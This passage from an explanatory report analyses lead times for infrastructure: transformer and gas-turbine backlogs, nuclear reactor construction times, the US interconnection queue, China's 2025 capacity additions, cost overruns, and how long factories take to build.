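|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth in demand | 0% | 16.0% |
| High growth | 14.5% | 28.5% |
| High growth and trade disruption | 25.0% | 36.2% |
| High growth and dynamic rating | 5.0% | 22.3% |

The trade disruption is a 70% cut in metal from countries that Yao and Dvorkin consider less predictable. Dynamic rating uses sensors to run transformers harder when conditions allow, for example in cold weather. Yao and Dvorkin assume this reduces the need for transformers by 10%.

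The shortage across all equipment is about 30%, a figure that Tuddenham's report mistakenly gives for equipment other than transformers. Excluding grid transformers, the shortage in the high-growth case is 78%, mostly of the electronics that connect solar and wind farms to the grid. Yao and Dvorkin point out that this is partly a result of the priority rule. Without that rule, transformers would run short earlier and other equipment later.

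In every case, the first shortage is of copper, in 2027. That date depends heavily on the assumed demand. In the moderate case, the equipment the country needs almost doubles, from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027. If developers spread those projects over several years, as they often have to, the shortage would start later.

The copper supply is even less certain. The study traces about 9,200 tons of copper to the manufacture of grid equipment in 2030, but the 632 GVA of grid transformers supplied that year in its high-growth case would need about 42,000 tons. A later adjustment in the method may explain the difference. Even so, transformers use only a small share of the country's copper, and the model leaves out prices. In a real shortage, transformer makers could outbid builders and plumbers.

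A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out factories. It shows no shortage in 2025 or 2026, when buyers were already waiting more than two years, so a general lack of metal didn't cause their delays. The model also counts all steel as one material, so it can't show a shortage of the special steel used in cores. Recycling old cores wouldn't help much with such a shortage, because melting them destroys the alignment of the steel's crystals.

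Yao and Dvorkin describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts, and say that limited factory capacity could make the real shortage worse. Dvorkin was less cautious when he told Trapnell that transformer shortages were likely by 2030 even without the fastest growth in demand. The model's moderate case shows a shortage only of transformers inside data centres, not of those on the grid. Dvorkin may well be right, but the evidence is the present queue for transformers, not the model.

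### New factories have lead times too

Supply can recover, as it partly has for distribution transformers, the small units on poles and in roadside cabinets. Utilities waited more than 100 weeks for them in 2023, but only about 30 weeks by 2025. Demand for these units had risen 34% since 2019, much less than for large transformers, and they come in more standard designs. Their factories also cost less to build. Central Moloney's new plant in Florida cost $50 million, compared with $457 million for the large-transformer factory that Hitachi Energy is building in Virginia. But Wood Mackenzie expected the shortage of three-phase units for data centres, factories and vehicle chargers to get worse.

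A new factory for large transformers generally takes three to four years to start producing. Siemens Energy announced its plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 2024 and expects to begin production in early 2027. Hitachi Energy's newest project is a $528 million factory in Gallman, Mississippi, where construction was due to begin in late 2026 and production in 2029, according to *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026). A utility that orders from an existing factory at the end of 2026 and waits the average 128 weeks will have its transformer by the middle of 2029, when the Mississippi plant may not have finished its first one.

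That plant also won't make the largest units. Its transformers will go up to 160 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and 230,000 volts, whereas a large gas plant may need a step-up transformer of 500 MVA or more. The new plant could still help indirectly if it takes orders for smaller transformers away from factories that can build both sizes.

Expanding an existing plant avoids some of the work of building on a new site, but the manufacturer still needs more trained workers. Hitachi Energy is spending CA$270 million to nearly triple output at its factory in Varennes, Quebec, and Siemens plans to increase its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Manufacturers across North America have committed nearly $2 billion since 2023. Most of the new capacity for large units will open between 2027 and 2030, so waits could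 shorten towards the end of the decade if demand growth slows.

Buying another manufacturer is quicker but adds no capacity by itself. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* that GE Vernova, the American maker of turbines and grid equipment, agreed in October 2026 to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes high-voltage equipment. The deal might give GE Vernova's factories a more secure supply of parts, but other transformer makers would gain nothing unless GE Vernova also expanded Trench's production.

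### Gas turbines and their blades

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and lets the hot mixture expand through rows of blades that turn a shaft. In the largest models, the mixture reaching the first row is hotter than 1,500°C, above the melting point of the nickel alloy in the blades. The blades don't melt because cooler air flows through fine channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects their surface.

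To make such a blade, the foundry pours the alloy around a ceramic core, which it later dissolves to leave the channels. It cools the metal slowly from one end so that the blade solidifies as a single crystal or a few long ones. A blade with many small crystals would slowly stretch and crack in the heat. Few foundries can do this reliably at the size a power plant needs, and they also supply aircraft engine makers.

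The discs and shafts that hold a turbine's blades start as heavy forgings, and only a small number of presses can shape the biggest ones. Turbine makers have to test a new supplier's parts before switching, because a broken blade can wreck the machine. If a company doubled its assembly halls without securing more castings and forgings, it would still produce about the same number of turbines.

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan dominate the market for large gas turbines. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US orders, according to the Russian technology news site ServerNews (*Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026).

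### GE Vernova is sold out until 2031

GE Vernova's published figures combine firm orders with slot reservations, which customers can buy to secure a future place on the production line before they place an order. The combined total rose from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). The company's chief executive, Scott Strazik, then expected it to reach nearly 70 GW by December, according to Utility Dive. It was 83 GW at the end of the year. By mid-2026 it had reached 116 GW (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

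The company makes about 20 GW of turbines a year. At that rate, the 116 GW its existing customers are waiting for would take 5.8 years, until spring 2032. But it has been adding workers and machines, and plans to reach 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, existing customers would have their turbines by early 2031.

| Period | Output (GW) | Left to deliver (GW) |
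|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 | 106 |
| 2027 | 22 | 84 |
| 2028 | 24 | 60 |
| 2029 | 27 | 33 |
| 2030 | 30 | 3 |
| Early 2031 | 3 | 0 |

This fits what the company was telling customers in July 2026, when it was taking reservations for 2031. Even if casting, forging and assembly take two years, customers spend more than half of that wait in the queue. The planned expansion brings the last delivery forward by only a little over a year, because most of the extra capacity arrives late. Siemens had a backlog of nearly 70 GW in August and was quoting lead times of three years or more.

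Orders have since slowed. GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, according to ServerNews. Assuming it delivered 20 GW of turbines a year, about 43 GW of those agreements came in the first half and 9 GW in the third quarter. Management still expected at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year. On the same production plan, that would take up its production capacity until late 2031. A customer who delayed reserving a turbine by six months, from July to the end of December, could therefore receive it about nine months later than if they had reserved in July.

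These calculations assume that everyone who has reserved a slot will take a turbine, but some will not. A developer may reserve a slot before it has a site, a permit or a buyer for the power, just as developers request grid connections for plants they never build. The deposit discourages this, but the more customers worry about missing out, the more of them will reserve turbines they may not need. The true queue could therefore be shorter than 116 GW, and a newcomer might get an earlier slot if another customer withdraws.

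Scarcity has made the turbines expensive. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt was on course to be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. A fifth of the company's roughly 100 gas-equipment customers are data-centre operators, who can often pay more than a utility to get power sooner.

### Why turbine makers are cautious

Turbine makers have seen a boom like this before. US developers opened nearly 200 GW of gas-fired plants between 2000 and 2004, after several states had introduced competition in their electricity markets. Too many companies built plants, and electricity prices fell. The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and developers cancelled orders or put finished turbines into storage. Manufacturers that had expanded for the boom were left with far more capacity than they could use.

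The market fell again in the 2010s as wind and solar power became cheaper. In late 2017 General Electric, which then owned GE Vernova's turbine business, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division, and Siemens announced about 6,900, mostly in power equipment. Some workers who would have been useful in 2026 had left the industry by then.

Suppose a manufacturer has 116 GW of outstanding orders and new orders settle at 20 GW a year. If it can build 30 GW a year, the backlog shrinks by 10 GW a year and takes almost 12 years to clear. If it can build 60 GW a year, it clears the backlog in less than three years, but two-thirds of its capacity is then idle. The smaller expansion is clearly better for the manufacturer, especially when customers will wait and pay high prices, but it delays their orders by years.

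Foundries face the same choice with even less information, because they see only the orders that turbine makers pass on. A turbine maker could reassure a foundry by promising to buy its castings for ten years, but the turbine maker would then bear the risk and want similar promises from its own customers.

### What buyers use instead

Some customers, mostly data-centre companies, no longer wait for a large turbine. They instead buy gas-fuelled piston engines, small turbines derived from aircraft engines, or fuel cells, which make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction without burning it. Piston engines and fuel cells don't need the large single-crystal blades, and their manufacturers make many units of the same design. A company can also start using the first units while it waits for the rest.

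The drawback of engines and fuel cells is their cost. A site that needs 1 GW would require 100 engines of 10 MW each, plus spares and maintenance staff. An efficient engine turns perhaps 45% of the energy in its fuel into electricity, compared with about 60% for a large plant that also uses the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam. The engines therefore burn about a third more gas for the same electricity. Fuel cells are more efficient than most engines but expensive to buy. Either may be worthwhile for a data-centre owner whose costly computers would otherwise sit idle for several years, but usually not for a utility that has to keep its customers' bills down.

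Using small generators can also avoid the wait for a large transformer. A 10 MW engine beside a data centre can supply it at a fairly low voltage, without a large step-up transformer or a connection to the high-voltage grid. Replacements for large transformers are at an earlier stage. One data-centre operator has ordered a solid-state transformer from GE Vernova, according to ServerNews. This type uses electronic switches to convert the current to a high frequency, so it needs a much smaller core. The unit ordered has a capacity of 6 MW, so it would take more than 80 of them to match a 500 MVA transformer.

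## How long does it take to build a power plant?

A construction crew can build a large solar farm or battery in about a year, and a gas plant in two or three. A nuclear reactor takes five to seven years in China, while the latest ones took 10 years in the United States and 17 in France. Most of the lead time for a US solar or wind project comes before construction, and the typical project starts operating about five years after its developer applied for a grid connection.

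The construction times in the table are approximate ranges for plants whose main equipment is ready when the crew needs it. The totals run from the first formal application.

| Plant | Construction | First application to operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 5 to 7 years (China), 10 to 17 years (US, France) | about 17 years (Vogtle 3, US) |
| Coal | 2 to 3 years (China), 4 or more elsewhere | 3 to 4 years (China) |
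| Gas, with steam turbine | 2 to 3 years | about 5 years (US) |
| Offshore wind | 2 to 3 years | about 10 years (Europe) |
| Onshore wind | 1 to 2 years | about 5 years (US) |
| Solar farm | 8 to 18 months | about 5 years (US) |
| Grid battery | 6 to 12 months | about 5 years (US) |

The five-year figure is the median for all types of US plant. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finds that wind farms and solar farms with batteries usually take longer than other types. A gas developer without a turbine has to add the wait for one, which can now last until 2031.

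### Counting reactors

World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) lists three reactors that joined the grid in 2025. Zhangzhou 2 in China took 62 months to build, Kursk II-1 in Russia took about 92, and Rajasthan 7 in India took 163. The median is about 92 months. The mean is higher, at about 106, because so few reactors open each year that one slow project raises it a lot.

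Published averages for reactor construction times differ partly because some are medians and others are means. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, usually quotes a median, which was 88 months (just over seven years) for reactors connected to the grid in 2021. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, whose editors are critical of nuclear power, quotes a mean for reactors connected over a decade, which recent editions have put at nine to ten years. Both measure from the first concrete poured for the reactor to its grid connection. Neither includes abandoned reactors, such as the two in South Carolina that their owners gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

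The two organisations also disagree about what happened in 2025. Mycle Schneider Consulting's *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025* (2025) counts four new reactors. RenewEconomy reports that two of these were in China, where the association counts one. Both organisations count 11 construction starts, nine of them in China, but the association places the other two in Russia, while the Status Report places one in Russia and one in South Korea. The Status Report puts the world's reactor capacity at 369 GW, compared with the association's 400 GW, mainly because it leaves out reactors that have been shut for years, many of them in Japan.

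China has 37 reactors under construction (bne IntelliNews, 2026) but has completed only one or two in a year because its programme is growing. Each reactor takes about six years to build, so by Little's law a programme of constant size with 37 under construction would complete about six a year. The reactors that opened in 2025 date from around 2020, when Chinese companies started only a handful. The nine that they started in 2025 should open around 2031.

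### The same reactor in different countries

China has built both of the reactor designs that caused so much trouble in the West: the French EPR, used at Flamanville and Hinkley Point, and the American AP1000, used at Vogtle in Georgia. Comparing the Chinese projects with the Western ones can roughly separate the effect of the design from the effect of the country.

| Reactor | Design | First concrete | Grid connection | Years |
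|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangzhou 2, China | Hualong One | 2020 | 2025 | 5.2 |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | 2009 | 2018 | 8.6 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | 2009 | 2018 | 9.2 |
| Vogtle 3, US | AP1000 | 2013 | 2023 | 10 |
| Hinkley Point C 1, UK | EPR | 2018 | 2030 (forecast) | 11 to 12 |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 2007 | 2024 | 17 |

China's first AP1000, at Sanmen, took almost as long to build as America's. A large part of the delay came from the reactor's coolant pumps, a new American design that failed in testing and had to be sent back for changes. The builders could not finish the reactor without the pumps, however many workers they had. China's speed advantage is therefore much smaller when the design is new and a key part comes from a single foreign supplier.

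A new reactor design takes longer to build because builders usually start before the engineers have finished the drawings. When a drawing changes, the builders may have to move a pipe, along with its supports and the cables beside it. At Vogtle, large prefabricated sections arrived late and with defects, and Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, went bankrupt in 2017. But Fuqing 5, the first Hualong One reactor, took only about five and a half years, partly because its design developed from reactors Chinese companies had already built many times.

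The EPR comparison is less favourable to Europe. Flamanville 3 took 8.4 years longer than Taishan 1, although Taishan's builders started later and learned from the French project's mistakes. Rework accounted for much of the difference. In 2019 the French regulator told EDF, the state-owned utility, to repair eight substandard welds in the main steam pipes before starting the reactor. The welds were inside the double wall of the reactor building, so EDF needed remotely operated robots to reach them. The repairs delayed the start by about three years, whereas the original welding would have taken a few weeks. The reactor was connected to the grid in December 2024 and took another year to reach full power.

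Lost skills make rework more likely. France began building its last reactor before Flamanville in 1991, and the US had finished only a few reactors since the early 1990s when work began at Vogtle. By then, many of the experienced welders, inspectors and site managers had retired. A new welder can learn the technique in a few months, but a company needs longer to learn how to plan thousands of welds and document that each was done properly. The World Nuclear Association attributes China's shorter construction times to building standard designs in series, which keeps experienced teams employed. The evidence fits this explanation, but Chinese companies also have domestic suppliers and cheap state finance, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

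### Hinkley Point C

EDF is building two EPR reactors at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. In 2007, EDF's British chief executive promised to turn on the company's first nuclear plant in Britain before Christmas 2017 (Watts, *Hinkley Point C Is Late*, 2026). By the time EDF approved the project in 2016, the planned start date had slipped to 2025. It later moved to 2027 and is now 2030 (World Nuclear News, *Hinkley Point C completes 620-metre tunnel for fish*, 2026).

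EDF's *Strong operational performance, positive cash flow, reducing net financial debt* (2026) attributes the latest 12-month delay to electromechanical work and puts the plant's cost at £35 billion in 2015 prices. Another year's delay would add £1 billion. Nuclear Engineering International notes that 2030 is still within the 2029 to 2031 range EDF gave in 2024.

The length of construction depends on which concrete pour is treated as the start. World Nuclear News counts from December 2018, with the base of the first reactor, which gives 11 to 12 years. Renewable Energy Industry counts from 2017, when workers had begun pouring concrete for other structures, and gives at least 13 years.

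In September 2016 the opening was a little over nine years away, and in February 2026 it was still more than four years away. In nearly nine and a half years of work, EDF had therefore brought the opening about five years closer. At that rate, the first reactor would open around 2034. That is probably too pessimistic, since the pandemic and thousands of design changes caused some of the earlier delay, but the record is a reason to doubt that the opening won't be delayed again beyond 2030.

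According to Renewable Energy Industry, the slow work is mostly piping and cabling. Electricians and pipefitters have to work in crowded rooms, in a fixed order, and they can't install a cable until the tray that holds it is in place. Adding workers helps only until the room is full. Faster manufacturing doesn't help much either. EDF (2026) reports that its turbine factory has cut the time it takes to machine a rotor from eight weeks to seven, which helps the factory but saves little time on a project that takes more than a decade.

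### The forges that make reactor vessels

The reactor vessel is a steel container that holds the nuclear fuel under high pressure. For a large reactor, it weighs about 500 tonnes, and it has to last 60 years or more because replacing it is impractical. Manufacturers build it from thick steel rings, each as large as possible to reduce the number of welds. They start with an ingot of up to 600 tonnes, heat it, squeeze it into shape under a press, then spend months on heat treatment, machining and inspection.

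Only a handful of companies can make the largest forgings for nuclear reactors, notably Japan Steel Works, Doosan Enerbility in South Korea and several state-owned companies in China and Russia. A forge needs a large enough press, and it also has to control carbon, which tends to collect in parts of a huge ingot as it cools and makes the steel there more brittle. This happened in the top and bottom of the Flamanville reactor vessel, forged at Le Creusot in France. The regulator let EDF use the vessel on condition that it later replaced the top.

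Forges don't seem to be delaying today's reactors. Most new reactors are in China, which makes its own vessels. At Hinkley Point, EDF had both vessels in place by mid-2026, according to its *2026 half-year results* (2026), but still had years of piping and cabling to do. Forges would matter more in a rapid expansion. The World Nuclear Association estimates that tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050 would require companies to start about six times as many reactors a year by the mid-2030s. They would need about 66 vessels a year instead of 11, and most reactors would also need several steam generators, which require large forgings too. EDF is preparing for a smaller increase in France by converting one factory to make reactor equipment in series and planning another for turbine parts.

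### How the US interconnection queue works

Few parts of a solar farm take long to make. In the US, the developer's main problem is getting permission to connect the farm to the grid.

The developer first asks the grid operator or utility for a connection at a particular place. Engineers then add the proposed plant to a computer model of the grid and simulate hot afternoons, equipment failures and other difficult conditions. If the new power would overload a line or transformer, they work out what the grid company must upgrade and estimate the cost. The developer usually pays a share. The two sides then sign an interconnection agreement, which sets out the costs and the terms of operation.

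Each plant's study result depends on the other plants in the queue. Suppose three solar farms need a $60 million line upgrade and each developer agrees to pay $20 million (the numbers are invented). If one developer withdraws, the engineers have to repeat the study. If the upgrade is still needed, the other two owe $30 million each. If a second developer withdraws because of the higher cost, the last one owes the whole $60 million, or nothing if its plant can connect without the upgrade. The engineers have to run the model again to find out which.

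Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory points out that regulators designed this process in 2003 for fewer and larger plants. Developers could also enter several sites to find out which was cheapest to connect. Reforms the federal energy regulator adopted in 2023 require bigger deposits and proof that developers control their sites. Grid operators now study projects in groups and give priority to those that are ready, instead of those that applied first.

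PJM, which runs the largest US grid, spent about a quarter of the time from application to agreement on new impact studies for the first group under its new rules. The three rounds of studies took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, according to PJM (2026), or 455 of the roughly 700 days between the start of the first round and the first agreements. But developers in this group had applied by September 2020, more than three years before the first round began. Engineers had done some studies under the old rules, so not all of the remaining time was spent waiting.

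### Five years for a one-year job

The queue held 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, 10% less than a year earlier, according to Berkeley Lab figures that the American Public Power Association reported in July 2026. The median project that signed an agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it, and the median time from application to operation was more than five years. Developers have withdrawn 75% of the capacity they proposed between 2000 and 2020. Over 40% withdraw even after signing an agreement.

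By Interconnection.fyi's own count, the queue held 2,273 GW at the start of 2025. During the year, developers added 481 GW and withdrew 733 GW, and 50 GW began operating, which left 1,971 GW. At 50 GW a year, it would take almost 40 years to build everything in the queue. No one expects all of it to be built, so the total is a poor guide to how much new power is on the way.

Many projects withdraw for reasons other than slow studies. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) links the peak in withdrawals in late 2025 partly to tax law changes that cut support for solar and wind, and partly to large groups of projects reaching the point where developers must pay more or leave. Proposed gas capacity, by contrast, rose 86% that year to 253 GW.

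Gas plants are also more likely to be built once their developers have applied. Berkeley Lab found that 17% of the gas capacity that entered the queue from 2000 to 2019 was operating by the end of 2024, compared with 15% of wind, 9% of solar and 5% of batteries. The share for batteries is low partly because few developers proposed them before the late 2010s, so most battery projects have had less time to be built.

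Waits may now be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 in 2025. Developers who withdrew did so after 21 months, compared with 35. Six months of data is too little to be confident in this improvement, and the median also falls if more of the new plants happen to be in Texas, where connections are faster. Future figures may also understate waits. In spring 2026 PJM removed 353 old requests whose developers had not reapplied under the new rules. Any developer who did reapply could appear in the data as a new arrival, without the years already spent waiting.

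Berkeley Lab found that plants built in 2024 took a median of 35 months to go from interconnection agreement to operation, compared with 11 months for those built in 2007. If a solar farm takes a year to build, about two of those three years are spent on other things, such as finding a buyer for the power, getting permits, or waiting for a transformer or for the grid company to finish its upgrades. Solar farms built in California since 2018 have typically taken over four years to go from agreement to operation.

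Texas avoids part of the delay with a different rule, called "connect and manage". Its grid operator, ERCOT, lets a plant connect without first paying for upgrades across the wider network, and tells it to reduce output when lines are full. Developers there wait an average of 23 months for an agreement, a year less than for the most similar type of connection elsewhere, but they risk being unable to sell all their power.

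### What China built in 2025

China added about 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, equal to two-fifths of all the capacity installed in the US. According to China's National Energy Administration, this included 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind. The research groups CREA and Global Energy Monitor counted 78 GW of new coal plants.

Capacity is the maximum a plant can produce, and solar panels produce nothing at night. The table converts the additions into average output, using rough assumptions about how much each type runs. It leaves out gas and hydropower.

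| Type | Added in 2025 (GW) | Average share of maximum output | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 14% | 44 |
| Wind | 119 | 24% | 29 |
| Coal | 78 | 50% | 39 |
| Nuclear (one reactor) | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| Total | 513 | | 113 |

On these assumptions, the plants built in one year could supply more than a fifth of US electricity use. China also installed about 62 GW of batteries, which store power instead of generating it.

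Critics of nuclear power often compare how much capacity each source adds. The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'* says the world added 180 times as much solar and wind capacity as nuclear in 2025, 793 GW against 4.4 GW. The same conversion, assuming reactors average 84% of their maximum output and new solar and wind farms 18%, gives about 39 times as much electricity from the new solar and wind farms as from the new reactors.

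Several conditions let China build so much in one year. Its factories can make about three times as many solar panels as the country installed, so developers did not have to wait for panels. Nearly half of the solar capacity went on roofs and other small sites close to where the power is used, and thousands of local crews could work on these at once. State-owned grid companies build long power lines to serve new desert solar and wind farms, and state banks lend to developers at low interest rates. The coal plants followed a surge in approvals in 2022 and 2023, when provinces permitted more than 100 GW a year.

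Developers were also rushing to meet a deadline, because solar projects that connected after May 2025 lost their guaranteed prices. They installed 93 GW in May, almost 30% of the year's total, and only about 7 GW in August. The 315 GW is good evidence of what China can build in a year when developers are rushing, but it probably overstates what the country could sustain every year. That total also depended on factories and supply chains that had taken two decades to grow.

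### How late do energy projects run?

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer at Oxford, has spent decades collecting records of large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that only 8.5% of more than 16,000 projects finished both on time and within budget. Their figures for individual technologies cover only cost. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014) measured both cost and delays in a sample of 401 electricity projects in 57 countries.

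| Technology | Projects in 2014 sample | Average delay | Average cost overrun (2014) | Average cost overrun (Flyvbjerg and Gardner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 180 | 64% | 117% | 120% |
| Hydropower dams | 61 | 64% | 71% | 75% |
| Coal, gas and oil | 36 | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Wind | 35 | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| Power lines | 50 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Solar | 39 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The two sets of cost overruns are so similar that they may come from many of the same projects, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. *Beyond economies of scale* (2025), a newer study from Boston University, also found overruns among 662 energy projects in 83 countries. The projects cost an average of 40% more than planned and finished almost two years late. Nuclear plants had an average cost overrun of 102.5%, while solar farms and power lines did best. Projects larger than about 1,560 MW had a higher risk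 of overrunning.

The average nuclear delay predicts Hinkley Point C's timeline surprisingly well. EDF's schedule ran for seven years, from December 2018 to the end of 2025. Adding the average delay of 64% makes that 11.5 years and puts completion in mid-2030. Hinkley's delay so far is ordinary for a nuclear project, and a government that had applied the average in 2018 would have had a better forecast than EDF's schedule.

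Some projects overrun by far more than the average, though. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's data, 55% of nuclear projects went at least 50% over budget, and the average overrun among those was 204%. Only 2% of solar projects went that far over budget. An investor in a reactor should therefore plan for a real chance of a cost overrun far above the average.

These studies measure lateness against a plan, so a technology with cautious schedules looks better than one with optimistic schedules even if both take equally long. Many of the 180 reactors date from the 1970s and 1980s, when US regulators changed the rules during construction after the Three Mile Island accident. China's recent reactors would probably do much better. A solar farm that waited five years for a grid connection can still count as on time if its owner set the schedule after getting one.

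### Do small repeated units finish faster?

Flyvbjerg attributes the pattern to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels on identical frames, and the crew repeats the same few tasks until the site is full. A reactor builder does many tasks only once or twice.

Repetition helps partly because people get quicker. A standard model of learning assumes that the time per unit falls by a fixed share r each time the number completed doubles:

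time for unit n = time for unit 1 × (1 − r)^(log₂ n).

Suppose r, the cut in building time with each doubling of the number built, is 10%. A crew that installs 1,024 rows of panels goes through ten doublings, so the last row takes 0.9^10, or 35%, as long as the first. A company that builds four reactors goes through only two doublings, so the fourth takes 81% as long as the first. The crew may finish its rows in a year, while the four reactors could take decades, and the people who built the first could retire in that time.

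Mistakes are also easier to correct on a solar farm. If the first row of panels is crooked, the crew can fix its method before installing the rest. An error in a reactor's steam pipes may go unnoticed until the building around them is complete. A solar farm's owner can also start selling power from one section while the crew builds the next, whereas a reactor can't generate any power until it is finished.

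One limit of this argument is that a country needs many more small units, even if each is quick to build. One of Hinkley's 1,630 MW reactors, running at 85% of its maximum, would produce as much electricity in a year as about 29 solar farms of 200 MW each in a sunny part of the US. A single crew building one farm a year would need 29 years to build them all. Solar power grows quickly because many crews work at the same time, which takes enough workers, land, panels and grid connections for all of them. Replacing the reactor's output at night would also take batteries or other plants.

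Modularity doesn't shorten the wait for a grid connection either, and may lengthen it because grid engineers have to study 29 connections instead of one. Berkeley Lab's data do show that very small plants connect sooner. Those under 5 MW took a median of 18 months from application to operation, compared with 56 months for those of 200 MW or more. But some of this difference comes from the rules rather than the size of the plant, since the time rises sharply at 20 MW, where a slower set of rules applies.

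Large units can benefit from repetition too, as China's reactors suggest. Britain is testing this at Sizewell C, which will copy Hinkley's design. Sizewell C has paid Hinkley £1.6 billion for its expertise and the benefits of building in series, according to EDF. But at Vogtle, the second new reactor took just over ten years from first concrete to the grid, slightly longer than the first, partly because managers moved workers to the first one to finish it.

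Small reactors have not yet been quick to build. Russia's floating plant, the Akademik Lomonosov, has two 35 MW reactors and took more than 12 years. China's HTR-PM, a 200 MW plant with two small gas-cooled reactors, took nine years, longer than Taishan 1, which is about eight times as powerful. Both small plants were the first of their kind. Companies that hope to make small reactors in factories argue that later copies will be much faster to build, but they would have to build many of the same model to test that.

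## How long does it take to build a factory, a smelter or a data centre?

A large factory usually takes two to three years to build, and the fastest take about one. Large AI data centres mostly take one to two years. Reaching full output then takes from a few months to several years, and some plants close before they reach it.

### What economists have measured

Economists call the delay between deciding to build a plant and finishing it "time to build". Koeva Brooks (2000) measured it in *The Facts About Time-To-Build*, using newspaper and trade-journal articles about companies in Compustat, a database of mostly American listed firms. In most industries, new plants took an average of about two years from announcement to completion. They took no longer in booms than in recessions, and large projects generally took no longer than small ones. Only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned their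 projects.

That 9% is surprisingly low, perhaps because companies tend to announce a plant once their plans are well advanced, and journalists may not notice when an opening date slips. *Delays in Public Investment Projects*, which draws on World Bank project reports, found delays of at least a year in almost 60% of projects. US developers of commercial buildings abandon nearly half of their plans before construction begins. Roads and offices differ from factories, but the gap is wide enough to doubt that 9% is typical of industrial projects.

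The US Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* covers only construction time. Manufacturing projects worth $100 million or more that finished in 2024 and 2025 took an average of 27.7 months. The average for all manufacturing projects was lower, at 11.3 months, because many were small.

Over this wider range, size clearly matters. Projects worth $1 million to $3 million took 8.5 months, while those in the largest group, which cost an average of $238 million, took 3.3 times as long. If the smaller ones cost about $2 million each, the cost rose about 120-fold. The elasticity, the percentage increase in time for each 1% increase in cost, is then

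ln(3.3) / ln(120) ≈ 0.25.

At that rate, doubling the cost of a project adds about 19% to its construction time. A company that wants twice the capacity will therefore usually get it sooner by building one large plant than by building two smaller ones one after the other.

The largest study of time to build, *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025), followed 106,626 projects in India, from factories to railways and irrigation canals. The 42,691 projects completed by March 2022 took a median of 2.5 years from announcement to completion, and a tenth of them took ten years or more. Manufacturing projects were among the quickest. Projects that cost twice as much took about 13% longer, a slightly smaller increase than in the American data.

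Fernandes and Rigato recorded only 5% of projects as abandoned, but they don't know what happened to another 31%, because the company that collects the data stops tracking a factory after 30 months without news. Some of those projects have surely failed, so the true share abandoned is probably well above 5%.

The study also shows that firms can partly choose how fast they build. From 2015, audits by India's central bank forced commercial banks to set aside more money against bad loans, leaving them less to lend. Fernandes and Rigato compared firms that relied heavily on the affected banks with firms that didn't. For each standard-deviation increase in exposure, firms started 7.5% fewer projects but completed unfinished ones at a 6% higher rate. A firm that is short of credit wants revenue sooner, so it concentrates on projects that are nearly finished. The effect is modest, since a 6% higher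 completion rate shortens an expected wait of two years by about six weeks.

### How the type of plant changes the time

Individual plants vary a great deal, even within one industry.

| Plant | Counted from | Counted to | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla car factory, Shanghai | Groundbreaking | First deliveries | 12 |
| Tesla car factory, Texas | Start of construction | First deliveries | 21 |
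| Ford battery factory, Michigan | Announcement | First cells shipped | 45 |
| Stainless steel rolling plant, Indonesia | Start of construction | Completion | 17 |
| Big River steel mill, Arkansas | Groundbreaking | First steel | about 27 |
| Kitimat aluminium smelter, Canada | Final investment decision | First metal | 42 |
| Plaquemines gas liquefaction plant, US | Final investment decision | First liquefied gas | 31 |
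| LNG Canada gas liquefaction plant | Final investment decision | First liquefied gas | 80 |

The Indonesian plant's 17-month build, which Petromindo's *Shengte marks key milestones in Indonesia nickel, stainless steel projects* calls a record, can't be fairly compared with that of the Big River mill in Arkansas. The Indonesian plant only rolls steel made at another plant, while Big River also melts scrap and casts it. The Kitimat project rebuilt an old smelter that already had its own hydroelectric dam. A company starting from nothing would also have to find several hundred megawatts of cheap, constant power.

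Both gas plants cool natural gas to about −160°C so that ships can carry it as a liquid. Plaquemines, in Louisiana, is close to existing pipelines and uses dozens of small, identical liquefaction units that a factory in Italy built while crews prepared the site. LNG Canada has two very large units on a remote coast, and its gas supply depended on a new 670-kilometre pipeline through the mountains. The pandemic also interrupted the work.

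Chip factories offer a rare comparison of similar buildings in different countries. Semiconductor Digest reports estimates from an executive at Exyte, a company that builds chip factories. An American factory takes 38 months from permitting and design to the start of production, whereas a very large one in Taiwan took about 20 months to build. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock.

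### Tesla's factory in Shanghai

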